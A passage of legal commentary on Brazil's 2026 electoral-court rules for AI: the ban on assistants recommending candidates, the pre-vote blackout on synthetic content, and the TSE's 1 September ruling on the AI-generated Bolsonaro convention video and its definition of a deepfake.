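The 2026 amendments also cover general-purpose assistants, which the 2024 rule did not. Cármen Lúcia, by then the TSE's president, had warned in January that AI chatbots could "contaminate" the October vote. Article 28, paragraph 1-C, now bars application providers that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritizing candidates or parties. Their systems also may not give opinions, indicate a preference or favour anyone "directly or indirectly". These restrictions apply even when a user asks for advice. Nunes Marques said their purpose was to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote. The same paragraph bars these companies from producing sexual images of candidates or electoral advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

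The 2024 rule applies to campaigns and lets their chatbots praise a candidate as long as they are labeled and do not pose as a real person. The 2026 rule applies to technology companies and bars assistants such as ChatGPT from recommending a candidate, even if they impersonate no one. The difference makes some sense, because voters expect a campaign's chatbot to be partisan but may take a general assistant for a neutral adviser.

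Articles 9-B and 28 could conflict when a campaign builds its chatbot on a commercial language model. The company behind the model is then offering an AI system whose automated replies favour a candidate, which Article 28 seems to forbid. That reading would ban most generative campaign assistants, even though Article 9-B allows them with a label. It is more sensible to apply Article 28 only to assistants that a company offers to the public under its own name, but the resolution does not include that limit.

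The new rule also doesn't define the line between information and advice. A voter who asks which candidate for governor has promised a new hospital wants a fact, but the answer may name only one candidate. A factual error such as Gemini's false report of a first-round winner in 2024 would probably not breach the rule, unless a court regarded it as indirect favouritism.

Paragraph 1-C sets no penalty of its own. Article 9-E's liability for failing to remove prohibited synthetic content might apply, since a generated recommendation seems to qualify. But removing an answer from a private chat does little good, because the voter has already read it. Prevention matters more, and the new Article 125-B requires providers to draw up plans for complying with Articles 9-B and 28, with measurable indicators and deadlines. The TSE's *Portaria nº 463, de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026) set out the criteria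 for these plans less than three weeks before the official campaign began. It required plans to allow independent measurement of how far a company had met its duties.

Telecom Live's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported six months before the election that AI chatbots were still answering "who is the best candidate?" even though the rules barred it. This was only about a month after the bar took effect and well before the order on compliance plans, so the report is weak evidence of what chatbots told voters in October.

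### The blackout around the vote

The other major addition is a blackout on new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure. It runs from 72 hours before the end of voting to 24 hours after it, which for the first round meant 1 to 5 October. During that time nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote such content, even if it is correctly labelled. Nunes Marques wanted to rule out unwelcome surprises at the most critical point of the election. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) described the measure as a ban on social media posts, but the provision is not limited to social media.

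For a few days, then, campaigns cannot use some of the content that Article 9-B otherwise allows, such as a labelled AI-generated still picture of the candidate. The effect on chatbots is less clear. A labelled assistant with its own name may remain online, but a language model composes a new reply to each question, and a reply that describes what the candidate has said arguably uses her statements. It is also unclear whether sending that reply to one voter counts as publishing it.

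Nunes Marques's summary suggests a narrower reading, because he described content that *modifies* a candidate's image, voice or statements, while the paragraph itself refers to content that *uses* them. An accurate summary of the manifesto should be safe under his wording. A cautious campaign could also switch its bot to stored answers for those days, since the blackout covers only new content. The distinction between scripted and generated replies, which the court dropped from the chatbot rule in 2024, would then matter again.

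### The Bolsonaro avatar

The court's main AI case of the campaign involved a non-interactive avatar. On 25 July 2026 the Liberal Party (PL) held its national convention in São Paulo and nominated Senator Flávio Bolsonaro for president. His father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, could not attend because he was under humanitarian house arrest, as Correio Braziliense (2026) reported, while serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt. The party instead showed an AI-generated version of him, which urged the audience "to open arms" to his son, according to AP's *Brazil’s electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026). The convention was streamed live on YouTube.

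The judges disagreed about the video before the TSE heard the case. Correio Braziliense's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026) reported that Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Federal Court, who had headed the TSE when it adopted the 2024 rules, was at odds with Nunes Marques, the TSE's new president. According to Jornal de Brasília's *Ministros do TSE veem interferência de Moraes em cobrança sobre IA* (2026), three TSE members thought that Moraes was interfering by pressing the matter and that it was for the electoral court to handle.

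By mid-August, the TSE's own justices also disagreed about how far the deepfake ban reached and what penalties to apply, according to Fuzeira's *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes* (2026). Meio News reported in *Ministra do TSE alerta para avanço da IA* (2026) that one of them, Estela Aranha, publicly defended voters' right to authenticity.

Meanwhile, the complaints multiplied. In *Deepfakes impulsionam judicialização nas campanhas de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro*, a column for the legal news site JOTA, Maia (2026) wrote that deepfakes were driving litigation between the two main presidential campaigns. Maia expected the court to ban AI videos that confuse voters and thought a ruling might ease the tension. An August TSE decision records one such complaint, about a video with 30,600 views. The complainant said it showed a figure resembling Flávio Bolsonaro in a demeaning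 fictional scene, without a notice that it was AI-generated.

Brasil da Esperança, the federation of the Workers' Party (PT) and two smaller parties, challenged the convention video. It asked for an urgent order, arguing that the video was an unlawful deepfake and electoral advertising before the permitted date.

### The ruling of 1 September

The TSE refused the request by 4 votes to 3. Nunes Marques wrote the leading opinion, and André Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira joined him. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha dissented. Cármen Lúcia was no longer among the seven justices voting.

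Nunes Marques reasoned that the convention was a closed event even though it was broadcast on YouTube. He said that support addressed to party members "is not necessarily to be confused with advertising directed at the electorate" (Abrão, 2026, *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro*). He also saw no sign that the party had used AI to get around electoral law. The same majority held that streaming a convention online does not automatically turn a declaration of support into early advertising, and that judges must look at the declaration's content, language, audience and context.

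The three dissenters accepted that the video might have been lawful inside the hall but thought it stopped being lawful once it went out live on social media, according to Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha, mas não vê ilícito* (2026). Their position seems stronger on the facts, because a presidential candidate's nominating convention is one of the most widely covered events of a campaign, and a party that streams it can hardly expect only members to watch. The majority's best reply is that parties routinely broadcast conventions, and that treating every endorsement made there as early advertising would also penalize ordinary speeches.

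The justices also used the case to define a deepfake. According to Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026), the content must be made or manipulated with AI, be realistic enough to simulate a real recording, and be used to create, reproduce or alter the image, voice or statements of a living, dead or fictitious person. Nunes Marques excluded stylized avatars, as well as drawings and caricatures that do not look real. Lower courts are to apply the definition to similar pending cases, according to Aqui Acontece's *TSE rejeita ação para derrubar imagem de Bolsonaro feita por inteligência artificial*.

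The court also held, by 5 votes to 2, that the deepfake ban applies only to electoral advertising. Meio News reported that Cueva and Azevedo Marques dissented on this point. Aranha evidently accepted it and disagreed with the majority only about the livestream. AP instead reported that the 5–2 vote was on the definition of a deepfake. Both accounts may be right, because Terra reported that the same two justices objected to the definition. Cueva thought content should qualify if it was synthetic and meant to help or harm a candidacy, however unrealistic it looked. Azevedo Marques argued that the existing resolution already banned deepfakes broadly.

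A recent precedent supported Cueva's position, the judgment in the Election Judgments collection in which the ban is described as objective. He had written it for a unanimous TSE, which ruled on 8 May against Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024. Leitão's campaign had used videos in which Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to endorse him.

The May decision and the September definition are compatible if realism refers only to how a recording looks and sounds. A video of Tom Cruise endorsing a mayoral candidate in Fortaleza can look real even if nobody believes it. The two are harder to reconcile if realism means being apt to confuse the voter, as Terra put it. A campaign could then defend a flawless fake by arguing that the scene was too absurd to fool anyone, a defence the court rejected in May.

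### What the ruling means for chatbots

None of these accounts of the ruling mentions the chatbot rule. The court had no reason to apply it to the video, because Jair Bolsonaro's likeness delivered a speech and the audience could not ask it questions. What follows is therefore an inference from the two texts.

The realism test should not apply to the chatbot rule. The test is part of the definition of a deepfake, whereas the chatbot rule forbids "any simulation" of a conversation, however crude. If anything, the ruling makes the chatbot rule more important, because some avatars that might have breached both rules now seem to breach only the chatbot rule. The table applies the ruling to the imaginary candidate Ana Souza and her volunteer Bia during the official campaign.

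| Campaign material | Deepfake ban after the ruling | Chatbot rule |
|---|---|---|
| Text bot that writes as Souza | Does not apply | Forbids it |
| Cartoon Souza that answers questions | Probably does not apply, unless it has a lifelike copy of her voice | Forbids it |
| Lifelike Souza that answers questions | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Lifelike Souza in a recorded speech | Forbids it | Probably does not apply |
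| Cartoon Bia that answers questions | Probably does not apply, unless her voice is lifelike | Allows it with a label |
| Lifelike Bia that answers questions | Forbids it | Allows it with a label |

Campaigns gained most in their use of invented characters. Before September, a strict reading of the deepfake ban could have prohibited even a talking capybara. A stylized figure now looks safe, though a realistic synthetic voice could still bring it under the ban, which covers voices as well as faces. The cartoon of Souza also carries less risk than before. It is still unlawful, but if it falls outside Article 9-C, the likely consequence is removal of the cartoon rather than the loss of Souza's candidacy.

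The advertising-only holding is more likely to weaken the chatbot rule, because a campaign might argue that a private exchange between a bot and one voter is not advertising. A good counterargument is that Article 33 of the resolution exempts private messages from the advertising rules when a natural person sends them by consent, and a bot is not a natural person.

It is harder to say how the rule applies before the campaign. If the PL had offered its members a chatbot imitating Jair Bolsonaro in July, weeks before electoral advertising became lawful, it would have been imitating someone who was not the candidate but is clearly an "other real person". The party could have used the majority's reasoning to argue that the chats were internal party business, not "campaign communication". But Article 3-C extends the chatbot rule to political content outside the campaign period, and party members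 are natural persons like anyone else. The court's test of audience and context would also count against a bot on a public website, where any voter could start a conversation. The court would be more likely to allow a bot that required a members' login.
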